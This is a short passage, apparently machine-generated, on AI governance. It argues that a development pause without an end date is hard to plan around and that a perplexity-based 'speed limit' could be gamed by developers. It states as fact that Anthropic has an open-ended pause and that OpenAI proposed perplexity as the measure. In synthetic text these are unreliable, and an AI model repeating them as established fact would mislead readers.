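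A pause also adds uncertainty about when it will end. A ministry can plan around a fixed end date, but Anthropic's pause doesn't have one. A speed limit would be easier to plan around if everyone could measure the speed. OpenAI has suggested measuring it by the perplexity of its base models, but that would miss gains from later training and from better software around the model. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its products improved much faster than the official figure indicated.
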